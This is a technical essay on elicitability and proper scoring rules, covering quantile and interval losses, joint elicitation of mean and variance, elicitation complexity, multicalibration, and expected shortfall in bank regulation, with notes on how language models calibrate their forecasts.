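| Absolute error | 0 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | any value from 0 to 100 |
| Pinball loss at 95% | 100 |
| Asymmetric squared error, τ = 0.9 | 50 |

A model trained on squared error could therefore answer 10 and one trained on absolute error could answer 0, even though both have the same belief and neither is dishonest or mistaken. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on the same problem with human forecasters. Survey designers often ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some forecasters may report means and others medians or modes.

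With his simulated asset, the ranking of the forecasters depended on the error measure. Besides the statistician and the pessimist, the simulation included an optimist who always reported 5. The pessimist came first on both absolute error and absolute percentage error, |r − y|/y, and the optimist came first on relative error, |r − y|/r.

Absolute percentage error deserves particular suspicion because it strongly favours low reports and businesses use it so much. In three of the surveys Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used it. To see how it favours low reports, suppose a bill will be 100 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The expected percentage error is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for a report of 100 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a report of 10. The best report is therefore 10, though the bill is nine times as likely to be 100.

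*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasts, avoids such mismatches by asking language models for the median and scoring the answer with the pinball loss at 50%. Its designers wanted more quantiles, but longer answers led to formatting errors that retries did not fix.

### Prediction intervals

A 90% prediction interval is a range that contains the outcome with probability 0.9. Many ranges do, so the request must specify which one. The *equal-tailed* interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Because both ends are quantiles, the sum of a pinball loss for each end elicits the interval.

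The usual loss for an interval forecast is the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a 90% interval from a to b, the loss is the width b − a plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. Raising b by one unit adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome is at least one unit above b. The two effects balance on average when the probability of an outcome above b is 1/20, and the same reasoning applies to a. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that a loss made up of one quantile loss for each end is equivalent to Winkler's if it treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when the interval and outcome shift by the same amount.

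A quantile can be a set of values, so there may be several equal-tailed intervals at the same level. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At the 80% level, the intervals from 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all valid and have the same expected score of 3, but their probabilities of containing the outcome range from 0.8 to 1.

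One might prefer the shortest interval that contains the outcome with probability 0.9. For the repair, this is the single point 0, while the equal-tailed interval runs from 0 to 100. The expected interval score is a loss of 200 for the point and 100 for the wider interval, so this score does not elicit the shortest interval, and in general no other loss does either.

Brehmer and Gneiting's simplest demonstration takes up an example of Frongillo and Kash. At the 90% level, it needs two beliefs:

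- Belief p spreads 90 percent of its probability evenly over the range from 0 to 1, and the rest evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest interval is [0, 1].
- Belief q spreads 90 percent evenly from 0 to 2, and the rest evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest interval is [0, 2].

If a loss elicited the shortest interval, [0, 1] would have a strictly lower expected loss than [0, 2] under p. If we mix a tiny enough share of q into p, the expected losses hardly change, so [0, 1] still has the lower expected loss. But [0, 1] now contains slightly less than 90 percent of the probability, so the shortest interval is now [0, 2].

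For continuous beliefs, the shortest interval passes the mixture test but, like the mode, cannot in general be elicited. If every density is symmetric with a single peak, however, the shortest interval is the equal-tailed one, and the interval score elicits it. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a reward can elicit the shortest interval when densities are positive everywhere, as they are for mixtures of normal distributions. They also show that no reward can elicit an arbitrary interval with at least 90 percent probability and no more than necessary.

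*Coverage*, the fraction of intervals that contain the outcome, is a useful check but a poor reward. A forecaster can get exactly 90 percent coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an interval that is certain to miss the tenth time.

Language models' prediction intervals have so far contained the true answer less often than they should. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models, all since superseded, by asking for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions. The questions were about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. When the prompt did not state a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%. For answers above 100,000,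 most models' coverage was below 65%.

Qin and Andriushchenko also computed Winkler's score on the logarithms of interval and outcome, so that questions with large answers would not dominate the average. This is still a valid loss for positive quantities, because the ends of the interval are quantiles. The prompt called for a lower end, a median and an upper end but did not specify how to divide the remaining 10 percent between the two sides, while the score is designed for an equal division. A model could lose points for giving a different 90% interval, though this would not explain the low coverage.

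In an earlier test, the requested confidence level had less effect. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models for estimates to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63 percent of the time, and its 99% intervals 64 percent. Intervals computed from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers did better, containing the answer 85 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. So at least part of the overconfidence came from how the model stated its uncertainty.

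Neither test involved training the models on an interval score, so the results do not show what such training would achieve. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using their logarithmic score as the reward in such training.

### When valid losses disagree

All the losses in a family have the same best report, and they also rank some imperfect reports in the same order. A loss is *order-sensitive* if the expected loss never falls as the report moves away from the true value in either direction. Under such a loss, if two reports err on the same side, the closer one is at least as good.

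For a single number, elicitability usually implies order sensitivity, as Fissler and Ziegel (2017) explain in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*. The main assumption is that the feature changes continuously when one belief is gradually mixed into another. Suppose the true value under p is t, and report x lies between t and another report z. Let q be a belief whose true value is z. As the share of q in the mixture grows, the feature moves from t to z, so for some mixture it equals x. Under that mixture, x has a lower expected loss than z because x is the true value. Under q, x has a higher expected loss than z because z is the true value. Expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under p and q, so x must have a lower expected loss than z under p.

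Ehm and colleagues prove order sensitivity directly for quantiles and expectiles, and their proof also covers quantiles that jump. The mode is an exception. If the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the mode is 0, but under a reward for exactly correct guesses, reporting 2 earns a higher expected reward than reporting 1, even though 1 is closer to the mode.

Order sensitivity does not help rank two reports that err on opposite sides. Suppose two forecasters estimate the mean cost of the repair, and one says 5 and the other 16.

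| Report | Expected squared error | Expected Poisson loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 925 | 24.96 |
| 10 (the truth) | 900 | 23.03 |
| 16 | 936 | 24.33 |

Both losses elicit the mean, but squared error ranks 5 above 16, and the Poisson loss reverses that order. More data would not change this, because the rankings are based on exact expectations.

Ehm and colleagues explain such reversals by breaking each loss into simple parts. Each part is the regret of an investor who can pay a price θ for a revenue y and does so whenever the reported mean exceeds θ. The regret is the distance between y and θ if the decision turns out wrong, and zero otherwise. Every Bregman loss is a weighted sum of these regrets over all prices θ. When the true mean is 10, a report of 5 leads to bad decisions at prices between 5 and 10, and a report of 16 at prices between 10 and 16. Squared error weights all prices equally,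 but the Poisson loss weights them by 1/θ, so mistakes at low prices count for more and the report of 5 has the higher expected loss.

Ehm and colleagues' Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average regret against θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every valid loss. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

The weights also affect training when a model cannot represent the best answer. Suppose small jobs cost 10 on average and large jobs 40, the two are equally common, and the model can only report twice as much for a large job as for a small one. Squared error is lowest when the model reports 18 and 36, and QLIKE is lowest when it reports 15 and 30. Squared error therefore brings the model closer to the true average on large jobs, and QLIKE brings it closer on small ones. A model free to choose both numbers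 would report 10 and 40 under either loss.

A lack of information alone does not cause this kind of disagreement. If the model cannot tell small jobs from large ones and must give one number for all of them, every strict Bregman loss leads it to report 25. Ehm and colleagues cite a general result by Holzmann and Eulert that if two forecasters make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed forecaster does at least as well under every valid loss.

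Fissler and Ziegel recommend that anyone who knows how much harm different errors do should use a loss that reflects this. Without that knowledge, the choice of loss is harder to justify, but one should still make it before seeing the data and tell the forecasters. Someone training a language model on quantities of very different sizes faces this kind of choice between Winkler's score and its logarithmic version. The same interval is best under both, but when a model falls short of it, the original score puts more weight on absolute errors and the logarithmic version puts more on relative ones.

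## Features that can be elicited only together with others

No reward elicits the variance alone, but many rewards elicit it together with the mean. The variance is the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y. Suppose the reporter states r₁ for the mean of y and r₂ for the mean of y². Squared error elicits each of these means, so under the loss (r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)² the only best report is the two true values. The variance is then r₂ − r₁².

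The reporter can also state the mean m and the variance v directly. Substituting r₁ = m and r₂ = v + m² turns the loss into

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)².

Each pair (m, v) corresponds to exactly one pair (r₁, r₂), so the true mean and variance are now the only best report. Features are *jointly elicitable* if a reward can elicit them in one combined report, even if some of them are not elicitable alone.

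For example, suppose a belief gives the outcomes 0 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. Its mean is 1, its variance is 1, and the mean of y² is 2. The expected loss from reporting a mean of m and a variance of v is 5 + (m − 1)² + (v + m² − 2)². This is 5 for the true report (1, 1) and 6 for the report (1, 0), which has the right mean but the wrong variance.

The argument that the variance cannot be elicited alone does not apply when the mean is reported with it. That argument relied on two people, one certain the outcome is 0 and the other certain it is 2, giving the same report, a variance of 0. When they report the mean and the variance, their reports are (0, 0) and (2, 0). These differ, so someone who thinks both outcomes equally likely can report (1, 1) without contradiction.

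### Reporting a prediction and its expected loss

The mean is the best prediction under squared error, and the variance is the expected squared error that remains when one predicts the mean. Frongillo and Kash show that a best prediction and its expected loss are jointly elicitable for other losses too. Let a be the prediction, L(a, y) its loss, and b the reporter's estimate of the expected loss. The combined loss is

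H(b) + h(b)(L(a, y) − b),

where h is positive and strictly decreasing, and H is a function whose derivative is h.

To find the best report, hold the prediction a fixed and write ℓ for its expected loss under the belief. The expected combined loss is then H(b) + h(b)(ℓ − b). If h is differentiable, the derivative with respect to b is

h(b) + h′(b)(ℓ − b) − h(b) = h′(b)(ℓ − b).

Since h is decreasing, h′(b) is negative, so the expected combined loss falls until b reaches ℓ and then rises. For any prediction, the best b is therefore that prediction's true expected loss.

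When b equals ℓ, the second term vanishes, leaving H(ℓ). H is strictly increasing because h is positive, so the reporter does best by choosing the prediction with the lowest ℓ. The best report is therefore that prediction together with its expected loss. If several predictions tie, the reporter may state any of them, but b is the same for all.

Both conditions on h are necessary. If h were constant, b would cancel out of the formula and the reporter could report any value for it. If h were negative, the reporter would want the prediction with the highest expected loss.

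Choosing h(b) = 1/b gives the loss ln b + L(a, y)/b, apart from a constant. For squared error this is ln v + (m − y)²/v. Up to constants, that is the negative logarithm of a normal density with mean m and variance v, which is a common loss for training models to predict both a mean and a variance. Because it comes from this construction, the loss elicits the true mean and variance even if the belief is not normal, as long as the belief's variance is finite and positive.

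The two losses for the mean and variance treat imperfect reports differently. The table uses the same belief as before, with outcomes 0 and 2 equally likely.

| Report (m, v) | Expected loss from the means of y and y² | Expected value of ln v + (m − y)²/v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the truth | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 1.19 |
| (2, 1) | 15 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 22 | 1.69 |

Suppose a model wrongly predicts a mean of 2. The expected squared error of that prediction is 2, which is also the best v to report under the loss in the last column. Under the loss in the middle column, the best v would be −2, so if v cannot be negative, the model does best to report v = 0, meaning no uncertainty. This is a reason to use Frongillo and Kash's construction when a model may not find the best prediction, because the best v is still the expected squared error of the mean it predicts.

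Fissler and Ziegel's loss for expected shortfall, a measure of tail risk, is a special case of Frongillo and Kash's result and gave them the idea for it. Brehmer independently proved a similar theorem in his thesis, and Peter Grünwald had already found a version of it in the theory of data compression.

### Why the prediction has to be included

The *entropy* of a belief is another best expected loss. For n outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero for someone who is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all outcomes are equally likely. If the reporter states probabilities r₁, …, rₙ and is scored by the logarithmic loss, the expected loss is −Σ pᵢ ln rᵢ. This is lowest when every rᵢ equals pᵢ, where it equals the entropy. For someone who believes rain has probability 0.7, the entropy is 0.611. Expected shortfall is also a best expected loss, up to sign and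 scale conventions, and so is the probability that one's best answer is wrong.

Best expected losses generally fail the mixture test. If two beliefs p and q have different best predictions, no prediction is best under both. The expected loss of any prediction under a mixture of p and q is the weighted average of its expected losses under p and q, so even the best prediction for the mixture has a higher expected loss than the weighted average of the two best expected losses. So if p and q have the same best expected loss, their mixture has a higher one.

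Frongillo and Kash use this fact to show that no reward can elicit the variance without also revealing the mean. Suppose a reward elicits a list of numbers that determines the variance, and two beliefs with different means lead to the same list. By the mixture test, their mixture leads to that list too, so all three have the same variance. But the mixture must have a higher variance because their means differ, which is a contradiction. The same proof works for the lowest expected loss and the prediction that achieves it, whatever the loss.

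For the entropy, the prediction is the whole distribution, so any elicitable report that determines the entropy of every belief over n outcomes also determines all the probabilities.

This means that a reward can't elicit a language model's entropy alone. As with the variance, suppose 0 is the best report both for a model that is certain of answer A and for one that is certain of answer B. Then reporting 0 also earns more in expectation than reporting ln 2 for a model that thinks A and B equally likely, even though that model's true entropy is ln 2.

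One can instead ask the model for its probabilities under a strictly proper reward and compute the entropy from them. If a cruder measure of uncertainty is acceptable, the model can give a much shorter report containing only its best answer and the probability that this answer is correct.

Sometimes the lowest expected loss can be calculated from the prediction that achieves it, so it adds no information. For example, dropping the y² term from squared error, (a − y)², leaves a² − 2ay, which still elicits the mean. Its lowest expected loss is minus the square of the mean.

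### How many numbers a feature needs

The *elicitation complexity* of a feature is the smallest k for which the feature can be calculated from some elicitable list of k real numbers. Lambert and colleagues introduced the idea, and Frongillo and Kash generalised it. Any calculation is allowed, but the list needs some restriction, because otherwise every feature would have a complexity of 1.

This is because one real number can encode a whole distribution. A belief about a real-valued outcome is fixed by its cumulative distribution function F, and F is fixed by its values at the rational numbers. There are infinitely many of these values, but they can be numbered first, second, third and so on, and a single real number can encode such a list. For example, two numbers 0.1234… and 0.5678… can be interleaved as 0.15263748…, and a similar scheme works for infinitely many. We can elicit the code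 by decoding the reported number and applying a strictly proper score to the resulting distribution. The correct code is then the uniquely best report, and it determines every feature of the belief.

Frongillo and Kash exclude such codes by requiring a list of k numbers to have an identification function with k components, whose expected values are all zero exactly when every number in the list is correct. Each component imposes one linear equation on the belief. A code is a single number, so it gets one equation, which must hold for only one belief because the code gives every belief a different number. But on the triangle of beliefs about three outcomes, a linear equation that holds at an interior point also holds along a segment through that point, so the code has no identification function.

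Requiring an identification function is a mild restriction in practice. The derivative of a smooth expected loss is zero at the best report, and under suitable conditions it supplies the identification function. Most lists that people can train a model to produce by gradient descent on a smooth loss therefore meet the requirement. For such a model, the complexity of a feature is the number of outputs needed to elicit it.

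| Feature | Numbers needed | Beliefs considered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | any convex set with at least two different means |
| k different quantiles | k | a rich set of continuous distributions |
| Variance | 2 | any convex set that includes all finite mixtures of normal distributions |
| Entropy over n outcomes | n − 1 | all distributions over the n outcomes |
| Entropy of a continuous quantity | infinitely many | a rich convex set of densities |

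To see why the variance needs two numbers, suppose one identifiable number were enough. The beliefs that give this number a particular value would be the solutions of one linear equation. Since the number determines the variance, it also determines the mean, so these beliefs would all have the same mean. But the beliefs with a given mean are also the solutions of one linear equation, so the two sets would have to be the same. All beliefs with that mean would then have the same variance, which is false for any reasonably rich set of beliefs.

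Eliciting the entropy of a distribution over n outcomes requires n − 1 numbers if every distribution over those outcomes is allowed. No feature requires more, because n − 1 probabilities determine the last one. For a yes-or-no event, one number is enough. The entropy is not elicitable by itself even then, but the reporter can state the probability of the event, and the entropy can be calculated from it.

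The sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws agree, also needs n − 1 numbers. If the reward can use two independent outcomes, one number is enough.

### Central moments

The nth *central moment* is the mean of (y − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean of y. The second central moment is the variance. The third, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, is the *skewness*, a measure of asymmetry. The fourth, divided by the square of the variance, is the *kurtosis*, which is high when extreme outcomes contribute a lot to the spread.

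The means of y, y², and so on up to yⁿ determine the nth central moment. Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that an identifiable report needs n numbers, even though two equations are enough to identify the mean m and the nth central moment c: the expected values of y − m and (y − m)ⁿ − c are both zero exactly when m and c are correct.

*An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (Jia, October 2026) proves the conjecture, with help from OpenAI's Codex. Eliciting the nth central moment takes exactly n numbers, for every n from 2 up, so skewness takes three and kurtosis four. Two equations are always enough to identify a central moment, so the gap between identifying it and eliciting it grows without limit as n increases.

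The theorem covers beliefs over any n + 1 distinct outcomes, even when restricted to a small neighbourhood of beliefs that give every outcome some probability. It also covers continuous quantities, provided that the set of beliefs is convex, the nth moments are finite and the first n moments can vary independently. The loss need not be smooth or even continuous.

The third central moment illustrates the proof. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the means of y, y² and y³, the third central moment is x₃ − 3x₁x₂ + 2x₁³. Suppose an elicitable report determines it, and two beliefs lead to the same report. By the mixture test, every mixture of them also leads to that report, so every mixture has the same third central moment. This moment is a cubic polynomial in the mixing weight, with leading coefficient 2h³, where h is the difference between the two means. It can be constant only if h is zero, so the report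 also determines the mean.

The rest of the proof is geometric. For a fixed report, the expected reward is a linear function of x₁, x₂ and x₃. As the report varies, the three slopes of this function trace out a surface. Jia shows that if the report consists of d identifiable numbers, the surface has at most d dimensions. At each point, the surface extends exactly in the directions perpendicular to the set of beliefs that share the report.

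The mean is constant on each such set, so the surface always extends in the direction of the first slope. Moving in that direction changes the mean, but Jia proves that it does not change the other directions in which the surface extends. The third central moment is also constant on each set, so the surface must extend in the direction (−3x₁, 1) in the second and third slopes. This direction turns as the mean x₁ changes, so both slopes must be free to vary. The surface therefore has three dimensions, and the report must contain at least three numbers. Similarly, for the nth central moment, the turning direction covers n − 1 dimensions.

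The mean and the third central moment are not jointly elicitable, although the pair passes the mixture test and has an identification function. This is surprising because, if the reporter's mean m were already known, a reward could elicit the third central moment alone, as the mean of (y − m)³. The two identification equations can be written separately for each value of the pair, but a reward has to fit all values at once. Adding the variance solves the problem. The mean, variance and skewness are jointly elicitable because, whenever the variance is positive, they can be converted to x₁, x₂ and x₃ and back.

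Anyone who mainly wants a number that is sensitive to extreme outcomes can use the best expected loss under (y − a)⁴, which takes two numbers to elicit instead of four. The construction above elicits it jointly with the best prediction a, which is generally not the mean. For a symmetric belief, a is the mean and the best expected loss is the fourth central moment.

Jia obtains the same numbers without requiring identifiability when the loss and the best report both vary smoothly, and also when the loss consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, even if it has jumps. Only quite irregular losses, such as those that use a code for whole distributions, fall outside all three versions of the theorem. The theorem also assumes a single observed outcome.

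### Auditing reports across groups

Elicitability also matters when checking a model's reports against data after training. A set of predictions can be calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups, because errors in one group can cancel errors in another. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. For example, if a model predicts the risk of a disease and the groups are women, smokers and people over 60, then in each group, 30 percent of those given a 30 percent risk must fall ill.

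The definition extends to other features by requiring that, in each group, the outcomes of the cases that received the report r have r as their true feature value. Noarov and Roth (2023) show in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under certain conditions, a model that reports the true feature value for every input is guaranteed to be calibrated in this sense if and only if the feature is elicitable. The conditions are essentially those of the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, plus the condition that the data may take any form in which only two different inputs occur.

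Calibration can fail for a feature that cannot be elicited alone, such as the variance. Suppose half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and a forecaster knows each one in advance. The forecaster truthfully reports a variance of 0 each time, but looks miscalibrated because the outcomes taken together have a variance of 1/4. Changing the reports does not help if they must be calibrated within each of several groups. For example, suppose the input reveals the outcome, and the groups are the inputs that lead to 0, the inputs that lead to 1, and all inputs. The first two groups require a report of 0 for every input, but the third rules this out because its outcomes vary.

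For elicitable features, Noarov and Roth give an algorithm based on the identification function V. It looks for a group and a reported value for which the average of V is far from zero. It then changes the report for those cases to the value on a fixed grid that brings the average closest to zero, and repeats the search. If a model gives 100 people in some group a risk of 70 percent and only 60 of them fall ill, the algorithm changes its reports for them to 60 percent. Each correction lowers the average of a loss that elicits the feature, so the process must end. The guarantee assumes that the expected value of V increases with the report at a bounded rate.

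Jung and colleagues showed in 2021 that the variance becomes tractable when the model also reports the mean. The audit then groups cases by both numbers. In the example, the model reports mean 0 and variance 0 for one kind of input, and mean 1 and variance 0 for the other, so the audit now separates them. Noarov and Roth extend this, under further regularity conditions, to any feature that becomes elicitable once another elicitable feature is known. Their algorithm corrects the two reports in turn. It covers pairs made up of the prediction that minimizes an expected loss and the minimum itself, such as the quantile and expected shortfall, if the loss changes at a bounded rate.

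The extension also covers the mean and the third central moment when outcomes are bounded. An audit can therefore use two numbers, although a reward needs three by Jia's theorem. Two are enough for the audit because it uses only identification functions, one for each value of the mean, and these don't have to come from a single loss.

In the online version of the problem, a forecaster makes one prediction per round for T rounds, and an adversary may choose the inputs and outcomes. For each predicted value, the error is the number of rounds with that prediction times the square of the average of V in those rounds, with the cases weighted to represent a group or some other test. The total error is the sum over all predicted values. Noarov and Roth's algorithm keeps this total to about √T, but it has to go through every group in each round.

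*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* lowers the error to about T^(1/3) for any elicitable feature whose identification function changes at a bounded rate. Over a million rounds, the error is about 100 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The best earlier efficient algorithm for means that handled equally general tests had an error of about T^(3/4), or 32,000. The new algorithm also meets a stricter standard, under which the auditor may choose a different test for each predicted value. It is efficient if a fast online learning method exists for the tests.

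The exponent comes from a trade-off between chance error and rounding error. The forecaster rounds its predictions to a grid of N values. Over the k rounds in which it predicts a given value, V adds up to about √k from chance and k/N from rounding. Squaring each part and dividing by k gives an error of about 1 + k/N², and summing over the grid gives N + T/N². Setting N to T^(1/3) makes both terms equal to T^(1/3). A forecaster who knew the probabilities in advance and rounded them would face the same two sources of error, and the algorithm comes close to that forecaster's performance without knowing the probabilities.

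Auditors have to sort reports into bins, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of values in a report (Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana, 2026, *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*). If a question has ten possible answers and each probability is sorted into bins of width 0.1, the nine free probabilities produce 48,620 possible bins, compared with 100 for a report of two numbers between 0 and 1. Each bin needs enough cases for a reliable average, so auditing the entropy through the full distribution quickly becomes impractical.

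When the report is a category, such as low, medium or high risk, approximate calibration is hard to define, because the category doesn't show how close the model was to reporting another one. Finocchiaro and colleagues replace the category with a number that determines it and that changes at a bounded rate as the belief changes. They show how to construct such a number, and a loss that elicits it, when the categories can be ordered so that only neighbours share a boundary and the boundaries stay a minimum distance apart.

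## Tail risk

People usually measure tail risk with a high quantile, an expected shortfall or, more recently, an expectile. We call the outcome y the damage, to distinguish it from the loss used to score a report. Expected shortfall at level α is the average damage in the worst 1 − α share of cases, so at the 95% level it is the average over the worst 5%.

Suppose a company wants to know how much damage outages could do next year. Under belief A, the damage is 0 with probability 0.94, 10 with probability 0.05 and 20 with probability 0.01. Belief B is the same, except that the worst case is 1,000.

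| Feature | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| 95% quantile | 10 | 10 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 12 | 208 |
| 0.95-expectile | 6.4 | 161.4 |

The quantile is 10 under both beliefs because it does not depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average damage in the worst 5 percent of cases. Under belief B, that 5 percent consists of 1 percent with damage 1,000 and 4 percent with damage 10, so the expected shortfall is 208.

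Expected shortfall is an average, so it can also stay the same while the largest damage grows without limit, if that damage also becomes rarer, as Kou and Peng (2014) show by example in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*. In belief B, for instance, replacing the 1 percent chance of 1,000 with a 1 in 10,000 chance of 99,010, and otherwise 10, leaves the expected shortfall at 208. Kou and Peng prefer median shortfall, the median of the worst cases. The median of the worst 5 percent is the 97.5% quantile, so a reward can elicit it, but it is 10 under both A and B.

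### Expected shortfall and its quantile

No loss elicits expected shortfall alone, because expected shortfall fails the mixture test. Take α = 1/2, so that expected shortfall is the average damage in the worst half of cases. If the damage is certain to be 1, expected shortfall is 1. If the damage is 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, the worst half contains equal shares of 2 and 0, so expected shortfall is again 1. Under the even mixture of these beliefs, the damage is 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. The worst half then consists of the 1/8 probability of damage 2 and 3/8 of the probability of damage 1, so expected shortfall is 1.25 rather than 1.

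Joint elicitation works because expected shortfall is a best expected loss. The prediction is a number v, and its loss is

L(v, y) = v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α).

One can think of v as money set aside in advance, with every unit of damage beyond v costing 1/(1 − α). Raising v slightly adds 1 to the loss for certain and saves 1/(1 − α) whenever the damage exceeds v. For a continuous belief, the derivative of the expected loss is therefore 1 − P(y > v)/(1 − α). This is zero when the damage exceeds v with probability 1 − α, so the best v is the α-quantile. There, the expected value of max(y − v, 0), divided by 1 − α, is the average excess over v in the worst 1 − α share of cases. Adding v gives the average damage in those cases, which is expected shortfall. (L is also the pinball loss divided by 1 − α, plus y, which is another way to see that it elicits the quantile.)

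In the worst-half example, the best v is 1 for the certain damage and 0 for the risky one, and the expected loss is 1 in each case. No single v gives an expected loss of 1 under both beliefs. For the mixture, the best v is 1, with an expected loss of 1.25.

The construction for best expected losses in the previous section now gives a loss for the pair (v, e), where e is the reported expected shortfall. If the damage cannot be negative and expected shortfall is positive, one choice is ln e + L(v, y)/e. Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, found a larger family. They write it for profits, and Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, give the version for losses. With 1(y ≤ v) equal to 1 if the damage is at most v and 0 otherwise, it is

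(1(y ≤ v) − α)(g(v) − g(y)) + H(e) + h(e)(L(v, y) − e),

where H is a function whose derivative is h. The pair is the uniquely best report under these conditions:

- h is strictly decreasing.
- For every e, the function g(v) + h(e)v/(1 − α) is strictly increasing in v.
- Every belief has a finite mean and only one α-quantile, and the expected loss is finite.

With g = 0, h must be positive, which gives the general construction again. Fissler and Ziegel also prove that, under further smoothness conditions, essentially no other losses elicit the pair. Their result contradicted a statement in Osband's thesis that any loss that elicits a quantile together with another feature must be a sum of separate losses.

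Acerbi and Szekely, two researchers at the financial data company MSCI, had earlier proposed a loss for the pair in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014). It requires choosing a constant W in advance, and it works only if expected shortfall is less than W times the quantile. Under belief B, expected shortfall is 20.8 times the quantile, so W = 10 would be too small. Acerbi and Szekely showed only that the true pair has a lower expected loss than nearby reports. Fissler and Ziegel then proved that it has a lower expected loss than all others.

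The table below gives the expected value of ln e + L(v, y)/e under belief B, at the 95% level.

| Report (v, e) | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| (10, 208), the truth | 6.34 |
| (10, 150) | 6.40 |
| (100, 208) | 6.68 |
| (10, 3,605) | 8.25 |
| (10, 12) | 19.82 |

The last two reports are wrong about expected shortfall by the same factor, about 17, but the penalty for understating it is much larger than the penalty for overstating it. This asymmetry comes from the choice of h and suits people who worry most about unforeseen disasters.

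The report (100, 208) has the right expected shortfall but scores worse than (10, 150), which understates it by more than a quarter. Kou and Peng object to joint scores because a pair with a better score can contain a worse forecast of expected shortfall. The objection is correct, but it concerns the ranking of imperfect reports, and the true pair is still the best report.

Fissler and colleagues show that expected shortfall, the mean of the worst cases, is one of several summaries of those cases that a reward can elicit together with the quantile. Another elicitable feature, such as the expectile, can take the place of the mean if the loss for that feature satisfies a monotonicity condition.

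### Coherence and expectiles

If a single number has to do the job, the choice depends on what else people want from it. In finance, a measure of risk is *coherent* if it meets four requirements:

- If one investment never does more damage than another, its risk is no higher.
- The risk of two investments together is at most the sum of their risks.
- Multiplying all damage by a positive factor multiplies the risk by that factor.
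- Adding a certain amount to the damage adds that amount to the risk.

Quantiles can violate the requirement that the risk of a combined position be no greater than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing. The 95% quantile is 0 for each loan. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the 95% quantile for both together is 100. A bank that measures risk by this quantile could report zero risk by assigning the loans to separate departments and adding their figures. Expected shortfall, which is coherent, is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the two together.

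Ziegel (2013) proved in *Coherence and elicitability* that expectiles are the only elicitable coherent risk measures among those that depend only on the distribution of the damage. The level τ must be at least 1/2 and less than 1, and τ = 1/2 gives the mean. (Ziegel works with profits, so the levels in the paper are above 0 and at most 1/2.) The theorem applies if the possible beliefs include every distribution with only two outcomes.

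The proof relies mainly on these two-outcome beliefs. For a coherent measure, the risk of such a belief is a weighted average of the two outcomes, and the weights depend only on their probabilities. Ziegel uses the mixture test to show that the odds of the worse outcome must be multiplied by the same factor whatever its probability. The τ-expectile does this with the factor τ/(1 − τ), which is 19 for the 0.95-expectile. The odds that one of the loans fails are 1 to 24, which become 19 to 24, so the worse outcome gets a weight of 19/43 and the expectile is 44.2. For both loans together, the expectile is 63.0, which is less than twice 44.2.

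However, an expectile depends on the good outcomes as well as the tail. Suppose that under belief B the company gains 100 in the 94 percent of cases without damage. The worst cases are unchanged, so expected shortfall is still 208, but the 0.95-expectile falls from 161.4 to 81.8. Someone who wants to know about catastrophes may not want good years to offset them.

Another common requirement is that when two kinds of damage always rise and fall together, the risk of their total equals the sum of their separate risks, since neither offsets the other. Kou and Peng showed that among risk measures that meet this requirement and some basic ones, only quantiles and the mean are elicitable. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (Wang and Ziegel, 2014) gave a shorter proof. Expected shortfall is coherent and adds up in this way but is not elicitable, quantiles are not coherent, and expectiles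 other than the mean do not add up. The mean is coherent, adds up and is elicitable, but it is a poor measure of how bad things could get.

### Can regulators check expected shortfall?

These results became controversial because of bank regulation. In 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing value at risk, the financial name for a quantile, in its calculation of how much capital banks need for their trading. By October 2013 it had chosen to replace value at risk at the 99% level with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. The two are almost the same for nearly normal losses. In one of Acerbi and Szekely's examples, expected shortfall is 2.37 and value at risk is 2.36. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, they are 5.04 and 4.54.

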